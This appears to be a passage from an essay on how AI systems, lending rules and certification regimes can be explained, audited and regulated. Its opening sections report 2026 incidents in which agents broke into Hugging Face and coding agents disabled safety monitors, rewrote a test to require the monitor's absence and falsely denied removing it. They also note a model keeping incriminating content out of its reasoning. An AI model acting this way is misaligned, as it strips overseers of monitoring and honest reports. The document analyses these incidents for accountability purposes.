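$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

The agents' training and circumstances offer a plausible explanation. The agents had earned rewards for getting around obstacles, then met obstacles they couldn't overcome legitimately. But a rising rate in a training run doesn't prove that the rewards caused the break-in. A better test would be to train a similar model without rewarding those shortcuts and give it the same tasks. Even if that model didn't break in, an investigator still wouldn't know which weights were responsible, or why some agents refused to take part when most joined.

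### A full record without an explanation

OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure is a better test of what written reasoning can explain because it concerned two much smaller incidents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes both. In one, a researcher asked an agent to search a workplace chat application and told it not to post anything there. When a safety monitor stalled, the agent first concluded that the instruction didn't apply to automatic safety alerts. A helper agent agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then reversed its conclusion and had the alerts to staff switched off.

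In the other incident, a user asked an agent to copy part of a program from an existing example. The example had no monitor, so the agent removed the monitor from the new version. It also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required its absence. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, the agent falsely said no. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* dates the incidents to October 3 and October 6.

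Investigators had the agents' instructions, actions and reasoning within weeks, but OpenAI still said it had no "satisfying explanation". The agents might have read ordinary instructions too broadly, or they might have had a particular tendency to avoid monitoring, and their reasoning is consistent with both. OpenAI plans to distinguish between the two explanations by restarting agents from the same point many times, giving them matched pairs of tasks and examining their internal activity.

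Suppose engineers run the copying task 100 times with a safety monitor missing from the example and 100 times with a usage counter missing. If the agent removes the monitor in 30 runs and the counter in 31, it is probably just copying too literally. If it removes the monitor in 30 runs but the counter in only five, it seems to treat monitors differently. The engineers would have to repeat this with other tasks before drawing a general conclusion. They would also need the original model, the only thing Wijk and colleagues couldn't get.

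Future investigators may learn less from written reasoning. According to the newsletter Transformer, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, the model in the October 6 incident, could solve, without writing anything down, mathematical problems that take an expert about half an hour. It could also deliberately keep incriminating information out of its reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledged that such control makes the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence.

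### Blame without a mechanism

In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the break-in, calling it "entirely foreseeable" because the company had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state sued without waiting for an explanation of the weights, and its case depends on what people at OpenAI knew and decided. The June alarm is better evidence of that than any circuit diagram would be.

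The complaint names two OpenAI entities and allows others to be added. It seeks court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct and up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards. These are still allegations, but they weaken Conjecture's suggestion that a company can escape responsibility by blaming an algorithm nobody can read, at least where investigators can show that staff received a warning.

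### Speed and depth

The time between the first sign of trouble and an official account of the cause runs almost opposite to what readability would predict.

| Case | First sign | Official account | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Legal advice, 2014 | Government concession, November 2019 | About 5 years |
| Horizon | Early error records, about 2000 | Judgment, December 2019 | About 19 years |
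| Uber | Crash, March 2018 | NTSB report, November 2019 | 20 months |
| Hugging Face | Alarm, June 27, 2026 | Two reports, August 26, 2026 | 2 months |
| Disabled monitoring | October 3, 2026 | None when OpenAI disclosed it | Unresolved |

The Hugging Face investigation was faster despite the opaque weights. The victim was a technology company with its own security staff and records, and it announced the break-in publicly. Robodebt and Horizon harmed individuals who had little money and no access to the evidence, while the organisations that had the evidence stood to lose by admitting the fault. The table covers only a few prominent cases, so it mostly shows that a readable cause can stay hidden for years if nobody with power wants to look for it.

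Architecture mattered more once the cause was known. The Australian government could identify the affected debts by the formula that had produced them. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) records that the government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Horizon's faults were also in written code, but they appeared only intermittently. Sorting the false shortfalls from any real thefts would have taken years, and much of the evidence was gone, so Parliament quashed the remaining convictions in bulk in 2024.

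OpenAI had no formula or faulty line of code to search for, so it had to use models to look for similar behaviour in millions of past runs, and it can't be sure they found it all. Its remedies also only make such behaviour less likely. In early experiments after the break-in, adding the instructions and controls from its commercial products made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. After the October incidents, OpenAI updated the reviewer that checks its coding agents' actions, so that it would block attempts to disable monitoring. That reviewer is also a trained model, so OpenAI will have to test it to find out how often it misses such attempts.

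## What law and certification require of a system's inner workings

No regulator had to approve OpenAI's agents before they ran, but lenders, aircraft manufacturers and makers of medical devices have worked under disclosure and approval requirements for decades. Those requirements show fairly concretely what institutions want to know about a system. If institutions depend on readable steps, as Conjecture argued, a system built from written rules, such as three lending rules, should meet the requirements much more easily than a trained network. Written rules do have this advantage in aviation, but only partly elsewhere.

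### Reasons for refusing a loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, require a US lender that refuses an application to give the applicant specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the rule, says in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that these reasons must match the factors the lender actually scored and that the lender can't leave out a principal reason. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

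The lender's three rules meet this easily. If a single factor leads to automatic refusal, the lender must name it, so the letter would give debt relative to income as the reason. It wouldn't have to mention the 40% limit or the applicant's 45%. If the payslip reader misreads an income, the applicant gets the same letter and might never learn of the mistake, although Congress wanted these letters partly to let people correct wrong information.

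Picking the reasons for a refusal takes more work with a scoring system. The commentary accepts two methods. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, taken either over applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or over all applicants. In the points system described earlier, a manageable debt earns 3 points, a job 2, a guarantor 2 and an existing account 1, and a loan requires 6. The refused applicant had only the job and the account.

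Applicants can score exactly 6 in two ways: both include the points for debt and the account, and the other 2 points come from either a job or a guarantor. If the two ways are equally common, applicants at the pass mark average 3 points for debt and 1 for a guarantor. The refused applicant is 3 points short on debt and 1 short on the guarantor, so debt is the main reason. The lender could instead compare the applicant with all applicants. If 30% of them have a manageable debt and 60% have a guarantor, the averages are 0.9 and 1.2, and the missing guarantor becomes the main reason. The lender may use either method, so the "principal reason" depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with, even though anyone can read every number in the system.

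### How lenders get reasons out of a network

A network does not assign separate points to each factor, so lenders use post hoc methods to explain its scores. A common one uses Shapley values, which divide the difference between a refused applicant's score and a comparison applicant's score among the inputs. The program starts with the comparison applicant, changes one input at a time to the refused applicant's value, and records how much the score moves. It repeats this for every possible order of the inputs and averages the results for each input.

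The nine-number loan network gave a score of 0.24 to the applicant with a debt of 18,000 and an income of 40,000. Suppose the bank compares this applicant with someone who owes 12,000 and earns 50,000, whose score is −2.05. The gap to explain is 2.29. If the program changes the debt first, the score rises by 1.09, and changing the income adds another 1.20. In the other order, income adds 0.76 and debt adds 1.53. The averages are

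$$\text{debt} = \frac{1.09+1.53}{2} = 1.31 \qquad \text{income} = \frac{1.20+0.76}{2} = 0.98$$

and debt is the main reason. If the bank instead chooses someone who owes 15,000 and earns 60,000, the same calculation gives 0.52 for debt and 2.15 for income, so the letter would blame the applicant's income.

Both calculations are exact. As with the points system, the answer changes because the comparison changes, so this problem isn't unique to networks. Size makes it worse, though, because the number of possible orders grows from two for two inputs to about 2.4 quintillion for 20. Software then has to estimate the averages from a sample or use shortcuts that suit only some kinds of model.

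In a footnote to *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. The main text states that a lender's failure to understand its own method is no defence. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addresses lenders who choose the closest reason on a standard form. If an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, the bureau wrote, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough.

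The imaginary letter that blamed a 40% limit would fail on the same reading, since the network has no such limit.

### What is left of the federal position

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The practical effect is hard to judge. In the circulars, the bureau explained to enforcement agencies how it read the law, but it created no new duties. The statute still requires specific reasons, and the commentary still requires those reasons to describe the factors the lender scored. A lender that can't identify those factors accurately is in breach whatever model it uses, but the bureau has dropped its explicit warning that a model's opacity is no excuse.

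The bureau made a larger change in April 2026, when it amended Regulation B. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists three main changes, none of which removes the duty to give reasons. The relevant one here ended liability for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others. Neutral criteria now break the rule only if the lender designed or applied them as proxies, intending to favour or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic.

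Disparate impact was a test of outcomes, so an investigator could apply it equally to written rules and to weights. A test of intention works much less well on a network. Nobody at the bank chose the loan network's stricter limit for poorer applicants. If most of those applicants belonged to one ethnic group, an investigator could have found the disparity under the old test from the lending figures alone. Under the new test, the investigator would need evidence that somebody knew about the result and wanted it, or at least kept the network because of it.

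The matter isn't settled. Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) reported in August that lawsuits against the revised rule were going ahead and that Illinois had adopted its own disparate-impact standard for credit decisions. In November, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

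### Bank supervisors and the definition of a model

Bank supervisors ask more broadly whether a bank has good grounds for relying on a model at all. From 2011, the main US guidance was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the two other federal bank regulators replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on April 17, 2026.

The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, divides validation into three parts. Banks compare a model's outputs with what later happened, monitor the model as conditions change, and assess its "conceptual soundness", which covers the design, the assumptions and the choice of data. Only the last part concerns inner workings, and where examining the theory isn't practical, a bank may use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. The bank could therefore run its network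 and its three rules on the same past applications and study the disagreements, without inspecting the network's weights.

The three rules wouldn't need this validation, because the guidance excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The nine-number network is in scope. The guidance also excludes generative AI and agents as too new and fast-changing, so a chatbot that decides on loans is out of scope. Management Solutions (2026), a consultancy, notes that the definition is narrower than the 2011 one, which also covered methods based on mathematical theory.

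Exempting rules makes some sense, since supervisors are concerned here with uncertain estimates and banks have other controls for ordinary software. But a bank that used Robodebt's formula, which divided a year's income by 26, could reasonably argue that it was simple arithmetic and outside the guidance.

The guidance also has little legal force. Regulators expect it to matter mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) announced the guidance to the national banks it supervises in *Model Risk Management* (2026). That bulletin also cancelled a 1997 text on examining credit scoring models and promised a request for information about banks' use of AI. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves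 many questions unanswered* agreed that SR 11-7 was poorly suited to language models but objected to removing it without a replacement.

The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026, with a framework for its examiners. The framework sorts uses of AI into four tiers by seven factors, including autonomy, explainability and provenance, and creates no new requirements, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). Consequences matter more than technical sophistication, so a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents, according to the framework as quoted in Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). Real-time credit decisions fall in the top tier.

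Examiners judge explainability by whether someone can trace an output to a rationale that satisfies legal duties, such as sending a letter that gives reasons for refusing credit. That letter lists a few factors but not how they affected the decision, so the standard requires less than the term "explainability" suggests. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports a related complaint from the campaign group Better Markets that the OCC's framework ignores the fair-lending risk when an algorithm refuses credit without clear reasons.

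### The European right to know the procedure

European law requires an explanation of an automated decision to give more than a list of factors. The leading case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit inadequate (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026). She relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions.

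The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on February 27, 2025 that the company had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The court suggested that telling a person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims that an answer would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

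If the bank uses the written rules, it can quote rule 2, which is the procedure it applied and which the applicant can understand. If it uses the network, the three lines of arithmetic are also complete and accurate, but they are the kind of answer the court rejected. The bank would do better to tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if their debt had been below 17,059, a figure it can work out without understanding the network's weights.

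It is unclear how far this extends. In a model with hundreds of inputs, many different changes would reverse a refusal, and the bank would have to choose which to mention. Explanations also don't show whether a decision was right. SmarterArticles mentions 2026 work by three researchers in Germany who argue that the most popular explanation methods can't show this because of their mathematics. The Shapley calculation, for example, split a gap of 2.29 between debt and income, and would have done so just as neatly if the network had been badly wrong about the applicant.

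The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness:

- Article 11 requires technical documentation, including the system's general logic, its main design choices, what it optimises for and where its training data came from.
- Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets the people in charge understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it.
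- Article 86 lets an affected person ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements.

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments, moved them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval.

A developer could document the loan network properly under Article 11 without knowing what any weight does, because the article covers choices that people made. Logs record inputs, outputs and times. Article 14 comes closest to requiring interpretability, but it concerns the system's abilities and limits, which a bank can establish largely by testing.

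The Act probably doesn't apply to the three written rules. Its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules people have defined. It includes systems that infer from encoded knowledge, so MYCIN and Cyc would probably count as AI. The GDPR right depends on whether a decision is automated, so it covers both rules and networks.

### Tracing requirements to code in aircraft

Aviation authorities come closest to requiring the reader-based check that Conjecture had in mind. Airborne software normally follows DO-178C, a 2011 standard accepted by both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart, EASA. Developers trace each system requirement to more detailed requirements and then to code, and trace the code back to the requirements. They must explain or remove any line that serves no requirement. They also write tests from the requirements and measure how much of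 the code those tests exercise.

The amount of measurement required depends on the harm a failure could do. For software whose failure could be hazardous, tests must achieve decision coverage, meaning that every decision in the code comes out both true and false at least once. Suppose the lender had to certify the requirement to refuse anyone whose debt exceeds 40% of income, unless there is a guarantor.

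```
IF    ratio > 0.40 AND there is no guarantor
THEN  refuse
ELSE  approve
```

| Test | Ratio | Guarantor | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | No | Refuse |
| 2 | 0.35 | No | Approve |
| 3 | 0.45 | Yes | Approve |

Tests 1 and 2 produce both outcomes, so decision coverage is 100%. But code that left out the guarantor would also pass both tests with 100% coverage. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, developers must therefore show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 3 differ only in the guarantor, and tests 1 and 2 only in the ratio, so these three tests are enough. A decision with ten independent conditions needs at least 11 tests by this method, far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations.

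Written as code, the nine-number network contains three decisions: whether $h_1$ is above zero, whether $h_2$ is, and whether the score is. Two applicants who each earn 40,000, one with a debt of 5,000 and the other with a debt of 40,000, make each decision true once and false once. Each decision has only one condition, so these two tests satisfy even the strictest level.

They reveal almost nothing about the lending policy. If someone changed the weight of 2.0 to 3.0, the network would still approve the first applicant and refuse the second, but the debt limit at that income would drop from 42.6% to 38.8%. Coverage alone would also miss a limit written in the code as 0.42 instead of 0.40. A reviewer would catch that error, because tracing puts the 40% requirement beside the line that contains 0.42. No requirement corresponds to the weight of 2.0, so the reviewer has nothing to compare it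 with. In a large network, the same short loop of code handles all the weights, so a single input may run every line.

Researchers have tried to adapt the measure to neural networks by counting how many neurons a set of tests activates. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020) found that tests designed to raise this count were no better at finding faults and produced less natural inputs.

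Proof is more promising for small networks. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked with 45 networks for an experimental system that warns drones of collisions. Together the networks took up under 3 megabytes and replaced lookup tables of more than 2 gigabytes. A program proved, for example, that a network would not advise a turn when the other aircraft was far away. Such a proof checks a requirement against the weights for every input in a given range, and nobody has to interpret a neuron. But the largest of these networks had only 300 neurons, and the method needs a requirement precise enough to write as inequalities, which "recognise a runway" is not.

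### How far aviation has got with trained networks

Under what EASA calls learning assurance, developers specify the conditions the network must handle, show that the training and test data cover them, and check that the trained network still performs as expected on the aircraft's hardware. This process traces requirements to data and test results. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation, covering systems that assist people or work alongside them. Rules for more autonomous systems would come later.

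In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA separates networks that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in use, and starts with the fixed kind. It also advises engineers not to describe AI as if it were a person, since responsibility stays with people. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, set up in 2019, has been writing a process standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. The standard was still a draft six years later, when EASA made its proposal. This delay is probably the best evidence that a trained network doesn't fit the existing method.

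Tracing code to its requirements does not show whether the requirements are right. Boeing's MCAS software pushed down the nose of the 737 MAX when a single sensor wrongly indicated that it was too high. The code did what its specification described, and 346 people died in two crashes. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) draws on safety engineering to distinguish reliability from safety. He argues that safety is a property of the whole system of software, operators, managers and regulators, so nobody can establish it by examining a model alone. By the same reasoning, examining code alone cannot establish safety either.

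### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices by mid-2025. For most of them, the maker had to show that the device was as safe and effective as one already on the market. Makers describe the model and its data, but the decisive evidence is usually how well the device performs.

An early example was IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The FDA authorised it in 2018 after a study of 900 patients at ten clinics, in which it correctly identified 87.4% of the people with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without. At those rates, among 1,000 patients of whom 200 had such disease, it would detect about 175 cases and raise about 84 false alarms. A health authority can decide whether that is acceptable without knowing how the network produces its results. However, the figures could change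 with a different camera or patient population.

Unlike a drug, a deep learning device can change after approval, because its maker can retrain it. Under a 2022 law, the FDA can approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The maker states what it intends to modify, how it will test each modification, and what risks the change could bring. The maker of a retinal device, for example, might plan to retrain it on images from a new camera and release the new version only if it still finds at least 87% of cases in a fixed set of test patients. Because the FDA approved the procedure and the pass mark in advance, a version that passes needs no new application.

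In 2016, the US Congress excluded some software that advises doctors from the definition of a medical device, provided the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. The exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. MYCIN, which could display the rules behind each recommendation, looks like the kind of program Congress meant to exclude. It is harder for a trained model to qualify, though its maker can try to explain the basis for its advice by describing the data and evidence behind the model.

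### Access to frontier models

No comparable approval exists for the most capable general AI models, and much of the argument is about what outsiders should be allowed to see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish these levels:

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit inputs and see outputs |
| Grey-box | See some internal information, such as the probabilities of different outputs |
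| White-box | Examine and modify the weights and internal activity |
| Outside-the-box | Read training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results |

They argue for white-box access partly because it makes audits more efficient. A black-box auditor of the loan network has to vary the debt until the decision flips, while one with the weights can calculate the flipping point, 17,059, directly. With a language model, an auditor can use the weights to find which small changes to a prompt would most increase the chance of a harmful answer, and so search for such prompts instead of guessing. An auditor with the weights can also train a copy a little further. If a model that refused to give dangerous advice gives it after this brief training, it already had the ability, and a thief who stole the weights could use it.

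Developers worry about leaks, so Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work at secure sites or through an interface that runs their analyses without letting them copy the weights.

The auditing exercises described earlier support giving auditors more than black-box access, but they do not yet support the claim that reading a model's internal activity helps most.

Most access depends on the developer's consent, as METR's did when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in on terms that OpenAI set. In the EU, however, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, when documents aren't enough or when it suspects a serious risk.

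By December 4, 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three main proposals to regulate AI, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to a comparison in the newsletter Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
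- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Unlike METR's investigators, evaluators inside a company could in principle get every kind of access listed in Casper and colleagues' table. But none of the measures Transformer describes would require a developer to explain how a model works before releasing it. The liability clause would reduce the need for an explanation, since an injured company would have to show what the model did and what harm followed, but would not have to examine the weights.

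### Which demands reach the workings

| Demand | Mainly concerns | Three written rules | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| US refusal letter | Factors scored | Name the factor in the rule that fired | Estimate the main factors afterwards |
| US model risk guidance | Testing and process | Out of scope | In scope unless generative or agentic |
| C-203/22 | The procedure, in plain words | Quote the rule | Describe what would have changed the result |
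| AI Act, high-risk systems | Documents, logs and oversight | Probably out of scope | Applies to credit scoring from December 2027 |
| DO-178C | Every line of code | Trace and test each rule | No accepted way to trace the weights |
| FDA authorisation | Performance on patients | Same evidence for the same use | Same evidence, plus a plan for retraining |
| US bills of late 2026 | Evaluation, approval and liability | Aimed at other systems | Aimed at the most advanced models |

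Only DO-178C requires someone to account for every part of the mechanism, and trained networks have made the least progress there. C-203/22 also concerns the mechanism, but a person's right to a plain description requires far less than a full account. In the other cases, an institution can get what it asks for by testing the system from outside and examining the people who built it.

Conjecture was therefore right about what one important institution demands, but too pessimistic about several others. Those demands may still be insufficient. For example, a refusal letter can satisfy Regulation B without telling the applicant how much debt to pay off.

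Written systems also have a less obvious advantage, because regulators often exempt them. The bank guidance exempts simple rules, the AI Act probably does too, and US medical law exempts some advice that a doctor can check. These exemptions rest on the assumption that somebody will read the rules and object to a bad one. Robodebt's victims would have benefited from a regulator that did not assume this.

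## Trained models that write readable, checkable software

XCON's engineers spent years writing and rewriting its 10,000 rules, and Cyc took about 2,000 person-years. Trained models have since made code much less work to write, so an organisation can now use an opaque model to write a readable program, then run only the program. The bank could ask a model for a lending program and check it before running it, and the model's weights would then play no part in any refusal.

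### How Voyager learned to play Minecraft

An early system of this kind came from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*. It plays Minecraft, a game in which players collect materials and make tools from them. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, writes short JavaScript programs, called skills, that control a character in the game. GPT-4's weights never change, so the system stores whatever it learns as code and as records of past tasks. It works like this:

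1. GPT-4 receives a description of the character's surroundings and possessions, along with the tasks it has completed or failed. It proposes the next task, such as making a stone shovel.
2. The system searches its library for the five skills most relevant to the task.
3. GPT-4 writes a program for the task, which can call those skills.
4. The program runs in the game, and GPT-4 receives any error messages. One early program tried to make an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist in Minecraft. GPT-4 saw the error and changed it to a wooden axe.
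5. A second copy of GPT-4, the critic, judges whether the character has completed the task and suggests corrections if it hasn't.
6. If the critic is satisfied, the program goes into the library. After four failed rounds, the system tries another task.

In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model systems the team tested. The team then put the character, with no possessions, in a new world and gave it four new tasks. The table gives the average number of rounds that successful runs needed.

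| Task | With the skill library | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (one of three runs failed) |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| Lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| Compass | 18 | 26 |

AutoGPT, a rival system, completed none of these four tasks by itself. With Voyager's library of stored code, it completed three of them at least once, so the code was useful outside the system that produced it. But each task had only three runs, and the rival systems had been designed for text, not games.

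Much of Voyager's success also depended on decisions that never became code. Replacing GPT-4's choice of tasks with a random order reduced the number of items discovered by 93%, and removing the critic reduced it by 73%. Someone who reads a skill can see how the character makes a shovel, but not why GPT-4 chose that task or why the critic accepted the result. The critic also made mistakes, such as failing to recognise spider string as evidence that the character had beaten a spider.

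### From craftChest to mineFiveCoalOresV2

Conjecture, which took Voyager as a model for its roadmap, noticed that Voyager's skill library got worse as it grew. The library contained sensible skills such as `craftChest` and `mineCoalOre`, but later also included `catchFiveFishSafely`, `mineCopperOreWithStonePickaxe` and `mineFiveCoalOresV2`.

Each of these programs is readable, but they hard-code details that should be inputs. A library with a separate skill for every combination of eight ores, four pickaxes and three amounts would contain 96 programs. A single program, `mine(ore, tool, amount)`, could replace them all. If the character sometimes fell into lava because the code didn't look below the block, a programmer could fix the single program once, but would have to find and fix the same fault in up to 96 places in the larger library.

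Wang and colleagues told GPT-4 to make its functions generic and reusable, but a skill entered the library as soon as the critic accepted its result in the game. The critic didn't check whether the code was well organised or duplicated an older skill. Newer models write much better code than GPT-4 did, but a system that accepts any program with the right result can still fill up with near-copies, a problem similar to the one XCON's engineers faced.

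### What an agent's framework leaves to the model

The 2023 framework by Sumers and colleagues helps separate the readable parts of a language agent from the rest. An agent has a working memory for the current situation and may have long-term memories for past events, facts and procedures. It can act on the outside world, or act internally by retrieving a memory, reasoning or storing something new. In a written loop, the agent proposes possible actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out.

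Voyager's skill library stores procedures, but Sumers and colleagues point out that an agent also has procedures in the weights of its language model, and it usually relies on the model to propose and evaluate actions. If the bank built a lending agent this way, its log might show that the agent retrieved the 40% rule, considered approving an application or referring it to a manager, rated the referral higher and made it. An auditor could follow every entry without learning why the model rated the referral higher. The model could add a written reason, but the Claude 3.5 Haiku experiments showed that written reasoning may not match the computation behind an answer.

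Sumers and colleagues also warn that letting an agent add procedures is riskier than letting it add facts or records of events, since new code can introduce bugs or undo restrictions the agent's designers wanted. A bank could reduce that risk by having a person approve each new procedure before the agent uses it.

### Programs that replace the model

In *AutoHarness* (2026), Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, write code to prevent illegal moves in text-based games. The model tested its code in each game and revised it based on the failures. For 16 one-player games, the team then had the model write programs to play the games themselves. These programs chose every move without calling a language model, and their average score was higher than those of two more powerful models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, which worked out each move during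 play.

Games suit this method because their rules are exact and a program can play as many practice rounds as it needs. The bank's lending policy is similar, but some tasks, such as answering a customer's complaint, have no agreed score for a program to improve.

Language models have also written readable theories. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025), Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a language model to write programs that predict how people, rats and fruit flies choose repeatedly between options with different chances of reward. In each round, the language model saw some of the best programs so far and wrote a new variation. Another program then fitted the variation's adjustable numbers to records of choices and measured how well the variation predicted them.

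For all three species, the search found programs that predicted choices better than the best existing hand-built models. Centaur had also beaten hand-built models, but what it had learned was stored in 70 billion weights. Castro's team could read the programs as hypotheses about how an animal learns.

Suppose a program stores a value of 10 for each of two options. After the first option gives a reward of 20, the program raises that option's value to 13, as the hand-built model described earlier would. Another line multiplies the other option's value by 0.9, which lowers it to 9. A psychologist can read this line as forgetting, delete it and measure how much worse the predictions become, which is much easier than finding forgetting in a network.

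However, some lines of the program may be harder to interpret than others. If the search rewards only accurate predictions, it may keep lines that improve the score slightly but correspond to nothing in the animal's mind. A program can also predict choices well for the wrong reasons, as Centaur could.

### From tests to proofs

Reading a program isn't the only way to check it. Engineers can also prove that it meets a requirement for every input, as researchers did for the small collision-warning networks. An engineer writes down a precise requirement, called a specification, and a proof checker confirms that each step of an argument about the program follows from earlier steps. For the lender, part of the specification might be

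$$\text{for every } d \ge 0 \text{ and } m > 0:\quad \frac{d}{m} > 0.40 \ \Rightarrow\ \text{decision}(d,m) = \text{refuse}$$

where $d$ is the debt and $m$ the income.

Proofs like this used to take too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models would change this, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an earlier stage, when Claude Code could complete many difficult steps but needed an expert to manage the project. Category Labs, a blockchain company, reports in *finding bugs that frontier models miss* that it spent four person-weeks in July 2025 on a proof that any transaction its network accepts can pay its fees. It now expects that agents could do more than 95% of that work.

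Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries, produced with the verification company Theorem. The project began with fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. Claude turned these tests into specifications and then wrote the proofs. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data into a library.

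EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the guarantee that the compiled test program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for any of the specified inputs under 64 MB. Testing could not establish this because the number of possible files of that size has more than 150 million digits.

The attempt to prove these properties also exposed bugs that years of testing had missed. According to RBC-Ukraine's Russian-language report *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, an image decoder had an error that appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. In a decompression program, subtracting too much from a counter could cause the program to write outside its allotted memory. Many counters can't represent negative numbers. If a 32-bit counter of this kind is at 3, meaning 3 bytes of space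 remain, and the program subtracts 4, the counter changes to 4,294,967,295 and the program continues as if it had that much space. Claude corrected bugs like these and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

### What people still have to trust

The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. That is about 750,000 lines for each entry point. Someone who read one line a second for 2,000 hours a year would need 25 years to finish. Nobody has to read them, though, because a checker called Rocq has confirmed the steps. People do have to trust several other things:

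- Rocq itself works correctly.
- The mathematical descriptions of the processor and of Linux match the real ones.
- The software runs under the conditions in the proof.
- The specification says what its users need.

The third condition excludes most users. The proofs cover programs for RISC-V processors that run one task at a time and contain their own copies of the code they need. In a passage quoted in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that most people use these libraries on other processors and with a different version of the standard code library. The proofs therefore don't directly cover the copy on an ordinary laptop.

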